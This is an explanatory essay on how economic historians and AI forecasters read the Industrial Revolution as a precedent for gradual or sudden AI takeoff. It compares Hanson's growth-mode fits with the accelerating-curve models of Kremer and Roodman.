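# The Industrial Revolution as evidence in arguments about gradual and sudden AI takeoff

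## What the Industrial Revolution and AI takeoff mean in this debate

The Industrial Revolution was the change from an economy of farms and hand tools to one of machines, factories and mechanical power. It began in Britain in the eighteenth century, and by the late nineteenth Western Europe and North America were following. AI takeoff is forecasters' term for the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a modest influence on the economy and on power to having an overwhelming one. The speed of a takeoff, and the warning people would get, matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to react in time. Direct evidence is thin, so forecasters look for precedents. The Industrial Revolution is an obvious one because economic growth around the world sped up after it and stayed faster, but forecasters draw opposite lessons from it.

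### What changed between 1700 and 1900

The usual chronology starts in textiles. John Kay applied for a patent in 1733 on the flying shuttle, which let weavers make cloth much faster, and Richard Arkwright opened a mill full of water-powered machines at Cromford in 1771. The St. Louis Fed's *Fruit of the Boom* (2026), an essay for students, builds its account around those two dates. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry writes in *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022) that other economies had begun to emulate Britain by the late nineteenth century, and that the United States had the highest income per head by the start of the twentieth.

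Broadberry estimates that income per head (annual output divided by population) grew by an average of 0.13% a year in England between 1086 and 1700, and by 0.48% a year in Great Britain between 1700 and 1870. At these rates, income per head slightly more than doubled in each period, taking 614 years in the first and 170 in the second.

England's population rose at the same time, from 5.2 million at the start of the eighteenth century to nearly 9 million at the end, according to a count by the historical demographer E. A. Wrigley and his colleagues, cited in a paper from the English school Habs Elstree (2025). Total output is population times income per head, so it grew faster than either.

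That combination was new. Land in a farming economy is more or less fixed, so each extra worker on an acre adds less than the one before, and a rising population tends to push income per head back down. Economists call this the Malthusian trap, after Thomas Malthus. Our World in Data's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020) describes it as an economy in which population size determined incomes. The trap also worked in reverse, and income per head rose sharply when the Black Death cut the English population after 1348. A factory owner can avoid this limit by adding a machine with each new worker, so that, in the St. Louis Fed's simplified version, the hundredth worker produces as much as the first.

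By Broadberry's figures, British income per head grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than in the decades after the Black Death, but in the nineteenth century the population was also growing fast. Sources disagree about when British productivity began to climb. Broadberry thinks England had started to escape the Malthusian trap long before the factories, whereas the St. Louis Fed describes some eight centuries without significant improvement.

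For the world as a whole, the figures are rougher and the break comes later. *Long-Run GDP per Capita* on GlobeChart, an anonymous website that republishes estimates from the Maddison historical series, gives world income per head as $467 in the year 1000, $1,102 in 1820 and $15,200 in 2020, all in 2011 dollars. That is growth of about 0.1% a year over the first eight centuries and 1.3% a year over the last two. The early numbers are imprecise, but a more than tenfold difference in growth rates would remain even if they contained fairly large errors. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) measures growth by how long the world economy takes to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. This took about two centuries around 5000 BC and ninety minutes when he wrote.

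### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and substitution

An economy grows exponentially if it grows by the same percentage every year. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double in size, is roughly 70 divided by that percentage, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. Broadberry's rates imply doubling times for income per head of about 540 years before 1700 and about 145 years after it. A growth mode is a long period in which growth stays at a roughly constant rate. On this view, farming was one mode and industry is another.

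In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Suppose an economy takes 100 years to double, then 50 years to double again, then 25, and so on. Since 100 + 50 + 25 + … adds up to 200, infinitely many doublings fit before year 200, and the formula gives an infinite economy on that date. No real economy can become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve can describe at most a stretch of history, and anyone who extends it into the future has to say what would eventually end the pattern. Bostrom mentions a plausible reason for this kind of growth in his account of the effects of farming, which is that more people have more ideas, and ideas travel faster where people live closer together.

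The last term, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input to production can replace another. If it is 0.5, and machine work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms raise the ratio of machine work to human work by only about 5%. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. For example, in the standard formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and two inputs that start out equal in amount and weight, increasing one input without limit while the other stays fixed can at most double output. Above 1, output keeps rising as long as the plentiful input does. Much of the argument about AI and growth is about whether the elasticity is above or below 1 when machines do most tasks and people still have to do the rest.

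### How long a takeoff takes, and whether it jumps

Writers on takeoff start the clock at different points. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a note for the research project AI Impacts, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, which takes in the whole build-up. Bostrom starts at the moment a machine reaches human-level general intelligence and stops at superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. He sorts the possible durations into three classes:

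- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries;
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
- a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes his argument. The speed of improvement equals the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Effort should rise when AI reaches human level, first because people invest more and later because the AI itself does most of the work, while difficulty probably stays level or falls. The guide does not accept this argument. Its weakest step, according to the guide, seems to be the claim that a single project would, within years at most, reach the point of supplying most of its own improvements. Google's search engine, for example, already makes Google's own staff a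 little more productive, but the gain is far too small to become self-sustaining.

The Industrial Revolution was slow by Bostrom's definition, on any account of when it began and ended. More than a hundred years passed between Arkwright's mill and the end of the nineteenth century. It therefore can't serve as a direct precedent for a change that takes days or months, and forecasters usually take from it the size of the speed-up or the shape of the curve.

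The words "slow" and "fast" mix up how long a takeoff lasts with whether it is continuous. AI takeoff could be both continuous and fast, with each level of capability following a slightly lower one and the whole rise taking only a few years. In a discontinuous takeoff, progress jumps far above the earlier trend, with little intermediate impact to give warning.

Samuel Martin draws this distinction in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, relying on Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a continuous takeoff. Christiano thinks that AI able to make the economy grow by, say, 50% in a year will come before AI able to make it grow by 100%, probably years before. In what he has called a "slow takeoff", world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years still requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano also says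 that people who work on AI safety roughly agree that progress will be very rapid after human-level AI, and disagree mainly about how much the world will have changed before then. If he is right, Bostrom's classes cover the period that is less in dispute, and the Industrial Revolution matters mostly as evidence about the period before human-level AI.

Whether the Industrial Revolution counts as a jump depends on the timescale. Martin points out that ten thousand years of world output fit a hyperbolic curve. One could call that continuous, since a single trend covers all of it, or discontinuous, since industry appears suddenly on a scale of millennia. He calls such trends "continuous, but fast" and reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new growth mode, which would appear as a step either in what AI can do or in the rate at which it improves. Bostrom's chart of world output over ten thousand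 years, on an ordinary scale, looks like a flat line meeting a vertical one at a right angle. On his chart of the years since 1700, the curve rises noticeably only in the last hundred years or so. The change would have looked more gradual still to a person living in Britain, because average income growing at 0.48% a year rises by about 27% over fifty years.

A sudden change in an economy could be a jump in the level of output or a jump in its growth rate. Output doubling from one year to the next would be a jump in level, and nothing like that happened in Britain. A jump in the growth rate would be a move, within a few years, from one steady pace to a much faster one. Broadberry's averages do show faster growth after 1700, but we can't tell from two long averages whether the pace changed over ten years or a hundred. Arguments about AI therefore depend on the dates that economic historians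 assign to British growth. The same issue arises with individual technologies. Martin's example is the gun, which developed from the arquebus to the musket to the rifle. It improved much faster during the Industrial Revolution than before but, in his judgement, never made a discontinuous leap.

### How the Industrial Revolution became a yardstick

Forecasters also use the Industrial Revolution to show how large a change they have in mind. Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* by describing two step changes in the rate of growth, the first brought by farming and the second by the Industrial Revolution, and considers what a third would look like. He puts little weight on the pattern and says the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rest on extrapolating past growth.

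Two years later, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) used the comparison to define transformative AI, roughly, as AI that sets off a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and he judged how important a cause could be by asking whether it could match the most significant developments in history. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were the first that came to his mind. Because two such events had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, he thought it a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented.

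Since this definition leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways, none of which requires it to do everything a person can. It could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with surveillance or autonomous weapons.

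Most people who encountered the short definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, according to Luke Muehlhauser in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. He attributes this partly to the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which typically refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Some scholars had nonetheless begun to use the term, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes.

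Karnofsky's definition specifies the size of the change but not its speed. An AI system whose effects took 170 years to work through the economy, as Britain's transformation did, could still qualify. Muehlhauser writes in a note that he does not necessarily expect the full impact to arrive within the period he is discussing, only a decent chance that AI will have more or less locked it in by then. Someone can therefore consistently expect transformative AI soon and a slow takeoff after it.

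The takeoff speed that the Industrial Revolution suggests depends on what kind of event it was. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) describes what different interpretations would imply, without taking a side. If the Industrial Revolution was a wildly improbable departure from the earlier trend, new technologies can sometimes change the growth of the whole world economy on their own. If economic history is a series of growth modes, the present mode may continue, with slower growth than an accelerating curve would imply, until a new and perhaps much faster one begins. AI Impacts' own plot of world output against doubling time, which it describes as very crude, puts the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend.

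On the gradual reading, the Industrial Revolution was part of a long acceleration in economic growth that had already begun. AI would therefore continue that acceleration, and its early effects would give warning. On the sudden reading, the Industrial Revolution moved the economy within a few generations to a much faster kind of growth that the earlier record gave little reason to expect, and AI could do the same.

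## World output fitted as separate growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a handful of growth modes, each far faster than the one before, and estimated what a further mode would look like. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this the main attempt he knows of to explore whether a still faster mode might follow the present one. Hanson's model forecasts a very sudden transition to the next mode, but in his fit the transition to industry was gradual, much more so than the transition to farming.

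Hanson revised *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* several times, and the numbers below come from the May 2000 revision. In the December 2000 version, Hanson still found that the transition to industry was the smoother one, but forecast a shorter doubling time.

### The data and a sum of four exponentials

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Hanson relied on a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated the early values from population. De Long assumed a simple relation between population growth and output per head, which seems to hold where people are poor. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures, which rested on a single source from 1960, with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people around 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. He measured output by the number of people it could support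 at subsistence level. The finished series has 54 points.

Scholars dispute how reliable the older population figures are, and the evidence is thinnest for the period before farming. John Hawks and his colleagues, from whom Hanson took his early numbers, concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth over that period, which is much weaker than finding that it occurred. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, later asked whether the people who estimated world output had done so independently of the exponential curves Hanson fitted to their estimates.

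The simplest way to combine several eras of growth is to add together one term for each, with every term growing at its own constant rate for the whole two million years. A fast-growing term starts out too small to notice, eventually overtakes the slower ones, and then largely determines how fast the total grows. With four such terms, Hanson got an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

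The growth modes have an advantage in this comparison because Hanson's sum has eight adjustable numbers (a size and a growth rate for each term), while a simple hyperbola has about three. Hanson also ran a fairer test, fitting his models only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. This is impressive, though Hanson knew how the century had gone when he chose the form of the model.

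Three of the sum's four terms correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The other has no obvious meaning, and Hanson labelled it with question marks. It has a doubling time of 58 years and dominates from 1730 until industry takes over in 1903. Hanson thought the fit needed this term only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

### A formula for sharp and gradual transitions

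Hanson therefore replaced the sum with a more flexible formula. If x is the old mode and y the new one, total output is

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When a = 1, the formula is the plain sum x + y. With a very large a, output equals whichever of the two is larger, and the economy switches instantly from one to the other. As a falls towards 0, the transition becomes infinitely slow. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. Hanson fitted it with three modes and one value of a for each of the two transitions, again giving eight adjustable numbers.

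| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

The CES fit has an average error of 1.7%, about the same as the sum's. Hanson preferred it and interpreted the two values of a in economic terms. On his reading, farming mostly replaced hunting because they competed for the same land and labour, and such a replacement can happen abruptly. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farms.

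Hanson says the modes "complement" each other when a is below 1, but the usual economic threshold is an elasticity of substitution of 1, which corresponds to a = 0. His industrial value of a = 0.094 gives an elasticity of 1/(1 − 0.094), or about 1.1, which is just above that threshold. The old mode can therefore delay the new one for a long time but cannot hold it back forever.

How long follows from a short calculation. In this formula the growth rate of total output is always a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes, and the weight on the new mode is w = yᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ). The odds, w/(1 − w), equal (y/x)ᵃ. Since x and y both grow exponentially, the odds do too, at a rate of a times the difference between the two growth rates. For the weight to rise from 10% to 90%, the odds have to rise from 1/9 to 9, which is a factor of 81. The time this takes is therefore

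T = ln 81 / (a × difference in growth rates).

Doubling times of 6.3 and 909 years correspond to growth rates of 0.110 and 0.0008 per year, a difference of about 0.109. Dividing the logarithm of 81, 4.39, by this difference and by a = 0.094 gives a T of about 430 years. If a were 1, as in the plain sum, the same change would take about 40 years.

With its midpoint in 2020, the 430-year transition runs from roughly 1805 to 2235. The doubling time of world output in the fitted model falls from about 95 years around 1750 to 60 around 1800, 27 around 1900 and 14 around 2000, with no apparent break. Applying the same formula to the terms of the plain sum in turn gives a similar picture. The change from farming to the unnamed mode starts in the 1530s and the change from the unnamed mode to industry ends in the 1960s, so the whole transition again takes more than four centuries.

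The transition to farming took longer in calendar years, about 2,400 by the same formula. But farming output doubled only every 909 years, so the transition took fewer than three doublings of the new mode, compared with almost 70 for the industrial transition. When Hanson calls the change to farming sharp and the change to industry smooth, he is describing the shape of the curve after adjusting for the two economies' very different growth rates.

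### Problems with the industrial mode

A date of 2020 for the arrival of industry looks odd. The programmer Hal Finney (2000) raised this on a mailing list when an earlier draft, which gave the date as 2019, was circulating. As quoted in Hanson's reply, Finney asked whether farming still produced more of the world's output than industry did. He also doubted that industry could sustain a doubling time of 6.3 years, since the Dow Jones share index had taken more like 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century. Hanson called these good questions.

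In the May 2000 paper Hanson accepts that the labels can't be literal and that much of the non-farm economy must belong to the "old" mode. He then looks for something that was already growing at the new pace before the world economy was, and his best candidate is science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output was doubling roughly once a century. The number of engineers in the United States had doubled every 10 years, and the number of "important" discoveries every 20. Hanson thinks this suggests, though only weakly, that the new mode is a way of spreading knowledge through networks of specialists. If he is right, the early signs of a new mode would be small activities growing much faster than the economy around them, rather than the number of factories and steam engines. But he also says almost all such activities slow down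 once the size of the wider economy limits them.

Another explanation for the late date is that industry reached different countries at different times. The forum essay *Phase transitions and AGI* drew a debate in which its author argued that the model puts the transition around 2020 because it covers the spread of industry from Britain and the Netherlands to the rest of Europe, then to Japan and beyond. On this account, the 430 years partly reflect how slowly industry spread, and the change within any one country could have been much quicker. A commenter objected that Hanson's industrial mode grows at about 12% a year, while Britain grew at less than 1% a year when its Industrial Revolution began. The author answered that mature industrial economies usually grow at around 3% and that only countries catching up grow much faster. But after seeing estimates of British growth back to the fifteenth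 century, he conceded that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

Growth since 2000 also counts against the model. If the world were halfway to a 6.3-year doubling time, growth should have kept rising. On the CES parameters it should have gone from about 3.7% a year in 1950 to about 5.1% in 2003, but Hanson later described growth over those years as relatively steady. The parameters also imply that world output would grow by a factor of about 2.7 from 2000 to 2019. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that it doubled. The sum of four exponentials does somewhat better, at about 2.4. Nineteen years is a short period that includes a financial crisis, so this isn't decisive, but growth showed no sign of approaching 12%. The CES model also did worse in Hanson's own test using data up to 1900. It predicted 22-fold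 growth over the twentieth century, because those data put the midpoint of the transition in 2060.

So the 430-year width depends on a final growth rate that the world economy has not come close to. Both of Hanson's fits spread the transition over centuries, despite quite different estimates of how fast mature industry grows, so the evidence for a gradual transition is stronger than the evidence for that particular width.

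### The forecast of a next mode

To forecast a new growth mode, Hanson assumes that two quantities follow the same distributions in past and future transitions. These are the number of times the doubling time halves and the number of times world output doubles before the next mode takes over. Each past transition is then one sample of what could happen next.

In the CES model, the doubling time halved 7.3 times with the arrival of human hunters, 7.9 times with farming and 7.2 times with industry, so growth sped up by a factor of about 150 to 240 each time. If the next transition matched one of these, a doubling time of 6.3 years would fall to 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks respectively. Hanson calls this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate.

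The precision is much less impressive than it looks. One of the three samples compares the growth of the human population with that of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years according to the fossil record. Hanson includes brains as the relevant earlier mode but acknowledges that brain size does not translate directly into world output. Only the other two samples are transitions between economies. The plain sum of exponentials, put through the same procedure with its unnamed mode included, gives next doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Because the two models describe the past about equally well, the historical data don't determine whether the next economy would double in two weeks or in four years.

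The date is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the CES model would put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson wrote. A comparison with the era of brain growth gives 2072. Counting doublings of the dominant term instead gives 2067, 2075 and 2120, and the sum of four exponentials gives dates ranging from 1963 to 2162. In Hanson's test from 1900, the models estimated growth rates better than dates, and he concluded that a new mode would probably appear within a century.

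The most useful part of the forecast for comparison with AI takeoff is how much warning it would give. Hanson plotted a transition to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, using the same value of a as for the Industrial Revolution. In his example, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its previous level in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, when people might first notice. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

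The formula for the width of a transition gives the same impression. With the industrial value, a = 0.094, and a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the new mode's weight goes from 10% to 90% in three years, compared with 430 years for industry. With the farming value, a = 2.4, it takes about six weeks. A transition that is "gradual" in Hanson's sense could therefore be over before most governments had finished a single legislative response. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 25, and each rests on a single precedent.

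The contrast also explains why both sides can draw arguments from Hanson. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he calls the past transitions sudden because each took much less time than the old economy needed to double once. A few centuries is short compared with the 900 years farming output took to double, but long for anyone living through the change.

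### Later dates, and AI as the cause

Hanson's forecasts of the doubling time have varied less than his dates. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message to a mailing list in June 1998, before he wrote up the fit described above, Hanson (1998) expected a faster mode within 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of the December 2000 version gives a doubling time in days, where the May version gives weeks, though Hanson writes only that history "weakly suggests" this. His wording on likelihood also softened. In May he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century, and in the later text that Karnofsky quotes, he wrote that it "could see" one.

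Hanson's popular essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, in circulation from 2004, still described the transition to industry as unfinished. The Hubbub's copy (2006) projects a new growth mode within about seventy years, with output doubling every seven to sixteen days. The IEEE Spectrum article widens the doubling time to between a week and a month, and describes the transition as either already overdue or due by around 2075. In its gradual case, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. Hanson remarked on Overcoming Bias that the article's published opening was a bit too bold, since his last draft had said only that such a discontinuity "may" follow. A later post there, *The Great Cycle Rule*, projects a transition of ten years or less at some point in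 the next century, after which output would double about every month.

Hanson's case for AI as the cause of the next growth mode comes from a separate argument about which inventions could matter enough, not from the fitted curves. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small share of a rich economy, so even a very large improvement in one of them would add little to total output. He says the same of advanced nanotechnology, which would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, by then less than 10% of American output. Wages, by contrast, make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and human time is scarce everywhere, so a machine that could replace human workers would affect nearly the whole economy.

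In 2008, Hanson thought the best chance of building such a machine within a century was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular human brain in enough detail to record every neuron and its connections, then running a computer model of it. He considered other routes to advanced machine intelligence unlikely to succeed soon. His economic argument requires only that machines, however they are built, do most important mental tasks about as well as people, and that factories can make them much faster than parents and schools can produce workers.

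Hanson's own work on mechanism gives much slower growth than his extrapolation. In a passage from his paper on machine intelligence, quoted by a reader on Overcoming Bias, growth is 4.3% a year without machine intelligence and 45% with it, so that output doubles every 18 months. This is about ten times faster than now, whereas the growth-mode pattern implies a speed-up of 150 times or more. In Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which is about the supply of investment, historical trends lead to the fast mode only after about another century and a half, unless some new technology greatly raises the return on investment. An 18-month doubling time would still be an enormous change, and Hanson points out that even with a two-year doubling time, output would double twenty times in forty years. But his figure for an economy that doubles in weeks comes from the historical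 pattern, and his explicit model of AI does not independently support it.

### No account of why modes begin

The pattern would deserve more weight if there were a reason to expect it to continue. Hanson suggests that a growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy may make more attempts at finding a new mode and so be more likely to succeed. Either mechanism would explain why transitions come after a certain amount of growth, but not why the new mode should be a hundred or more times faster than the old one. Hanson also estimates the threshold only from the dates of the transitions he wants to explain.

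Karnofsky regards the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but sees no very strong reason to think that growth modes follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed. Roodman objects to the model itself. Every term in Hanson's sum grows at a constant rate from the beginning, so the growth processes behind farming and industry must already have been present in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, only too small to detect. With a doubling time of 15 years, the industrial term in the year 1 would have been about 10⁻³⁸ of its size in 1903, which is too small to correspond to any workshop or group of scholars in the Roman Empire. The term makes sense as a convenient description of growth after industry got going, but then the model doesn't explain how industrial growth began, which is what people most want it to explain.

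Roodman also observes that a long enough chain of such modes would resemble a hyperbola. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and each doubles a hundred times faster than the last, the eras get shorter and converge on a finite date, as doubling times do in hyperbolic growth. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the process within a few decades of the next transition. Still, his steps and a single accelerating curve can lead to nearly the same outcome, and they differ mainly in what they imply about the years just before growth speeds up. A commenter in the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* suggested generating random histories from a smoothly accelerating model and fitting Hanson's exponentials to them, and guessed that these histories would look about as much like a series of modes as the real one does.

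## World output fitted as one accelerating curve

Other researchers fit the whole record with a single process in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds a still larger population. If this loop ran without a break from early farming to the twentieth century, growth was already speeding up thousands of years before the first factory, and industrialization was when it became fast enough for people to notice. This is the main statistical case for the gradual reading of the Industrial Revolution. The single-process model needs fewer adjustable parameters than Hanson's growth modes, but it relies heavily on ancient population estimates, many of which are little better than guesses.

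### A growth rate that rises with size

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot published an early version in the journal *Science* in 1960. As Roodman retells it, their reasoning starts from something odd about exponential growth. If two populations that never meet each grow by 1% a year, their total also grows by 1% a year, so contact between people makes no difference. Real people compete for land and food, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. Both effects depend on how many people there are. In Roodman's notation, the equation they arrived at is

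g = s × y^B,

where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the population (or, in later work, of world output) and s is a constant. B measures how strongly growth responds to size, since doubling y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B.

If B = 0, growth is exponential. If B is even slightly above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes r = 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. If the doubling now starting takes one unit of time, output would reach infinity after 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) units.

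| B | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to infinity, in lengths of the doubling now starting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | never |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 15 |
| 0.55 | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Roodman's preferred estimate from world output since 10,000 BC is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, an economy just starting a 20-year doubling would reach infinite output in about 63 years.

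Von Foerster's group fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates and projected that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The choice of a Friday the 13th was presumably a joke, but the curve fit past population well, and later writers wanted to know why.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), gave the equation an economic basis by combining two assumptions. The first is the Malthusian trap, in which better technology ends up supporting more people at the same income. With land fixed, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number below 1, so income per head is A × p^(α−1). If α is two-thirds, population grows three times as fast as technology.

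The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something. An idea takes the same effort to find whether ten people use it or ten million, and one person's use of it leaves it available to everyone else. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people. Since population grows in step with technology, its growth rate is also proportional to its size, which means B = 1.

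In Kremer's model, growth depends on the number of people whose ideas eventually reach each other, so the model does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology that people elsewhere invented.

The loop also does not need B to be exactly 1. Kremer's simple version assumes that each invention raises technology by a fixed percentage. The economist Charles Jones objected that this was arbitrary and hard to reconcile with growth after the Second World War, which did not keep speeding up. Kremer then worked out the case in which each invention adds a fixed amount instead. Population growth becomes proportional to roughly p^(2/3), so the feedback is weaker but growth still accelerates.

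To test the model, Kremer assembled estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990 and regressed the growth rate in each interval on the population at its start. The slope was 0.52 percentage points of annual growth per billion people, with a standard error of 0.03, and the intercept was close to zero, as the theory requires. The fitted line gives growth of 1.6% a year for the 1960s, when there were about 3 billion people, compared with 2.0% in the data. The slope depends on the choice of observations, though, and roughly doubled to 1.11 with eleven evenly spaced ones.

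Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other and so could not share inventions. Those with more land, and hence larger initial populations, had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison doesn't depend on the shape of a curve through world totals, so it provides a separate test of the claim that larger populations produce more new ideas.

### How a smooth loop can look like a break

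The model Kremer tested has one growing quantity, but growth also accelerates when output is invested in several inputs. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives a simple example. An economy starts with 1 unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces 1 unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, though the economy's rules stayed the same.

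In standard growth theory, growth settles at a constant rate because Robert Solow assumed in his classic model that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, unaffected by output. Roodman finds that when output feeds back into every input, steady growth is essentially impossible, and the economy either shrinks towards nothing or grows explosively.

A simulation in Roodman's technical paper shows how a single process can produce what looks like an industrial revolution. Population starts at 1 and the other inputs at 0.03117. The economy stays close to stagnation for a very long time and then explodes around 1800, a date Roodman got by choosing the starting values. When he starts the other inputs at 0.03107 instead, the economy never takes off. So a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise is not by itself evidence against a single process, and an observer can infer little from the flat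 stretch about what will follow.

### Roodman's test of the Industrial Revolution

Kremer's regression treats each interval's error as a separate random draw added at the end. But in a process with feedback, a plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy and therefore all its later growth. Roodman built a model in which random shocks arrive continuously and their effects compound. He fitted it to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He chose output over population because he thinks it better reflects an economy's capacity to innovate.

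He then used the fitted model to generate alternative histories from the same starting point, $1.6 billion of output in 10,000 BC. In a batch of twenty, one exploded by 3000 BC, while others still had not by AD 5000. The actual record mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of such histories. That is a good fit, but the model was fitted to data that included the Industrial Revolution, so it doesn't show that the Industrial Revolution could have been predicted from the earlier record.

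Roodman refitted the model using only data up to 1700 and simulated many continuations to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion in 1990 prices, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so only about one in twenty exceeded it. In a later forum comment he reported a p value of about 0.1, which matches that percentile if equally extreme low outcomes are also counted. On this measure, early industrial growth was fairly high but within the range that chance could produce.

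The next two observations are harder to attribute to chance. Roodman repeated the exercise for each later date, adding the newer data each time, and output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the fast growth up to 1820. If the model were right, the fourteen results should scatter evenly between 0 and 100%. The chance that three particular results in a row would all be above 90% is one in a thousand, and the chance of such a run somewhere among the fourteen is about one in a hundred. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model isn't flexible enough to accommodate so large and sudden a change.

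This makes the near-perfect fit in AI Impacts' plot less impressive. The agricultural and industrial revolutions also look like ripples on a straight line in Roodman's own chart, but both of its axes are logarithmic, which makes a deviation that lasted a century look small. The model's random element is also very large. Christiano guessed, without checking, that someone using Roodman's model in the year 1000 would have dated the Industrial Revolution with a standard deviation of 500 to 1,000 years, so an industrial revolution in 1300 or 2300 would also have been roughly on trend. A curve this loose can support the claim that faster growth was coming eventually, but it provides very little evidence about warning on the scale of decades.

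### The projected date, and the end of the loop

Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. He doesn't take either number literally, because real innovations arrive in finite steps and take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but not very large output. When he adds natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

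Another reason to doubt the date is that the economy has for decades grown more slowly than the model predicts for its size. Without the random shocks, a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 must already be growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. Actual growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged about 3.7% a year. Starting the same curve from that growth rate moves infinity to about 2068. Roodman's last four results, all since 1990, are also low relative to the model's predictions.

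The fairly clear explanation for the slowdown is that births stopped rising with output. For most of history, extra output meant more surviving children, some of whom became inventors. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–2020. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after von Foerster's paper, and has since fallen by half. Output kept growing, but more of it went into raising incomes than into supporting more people.

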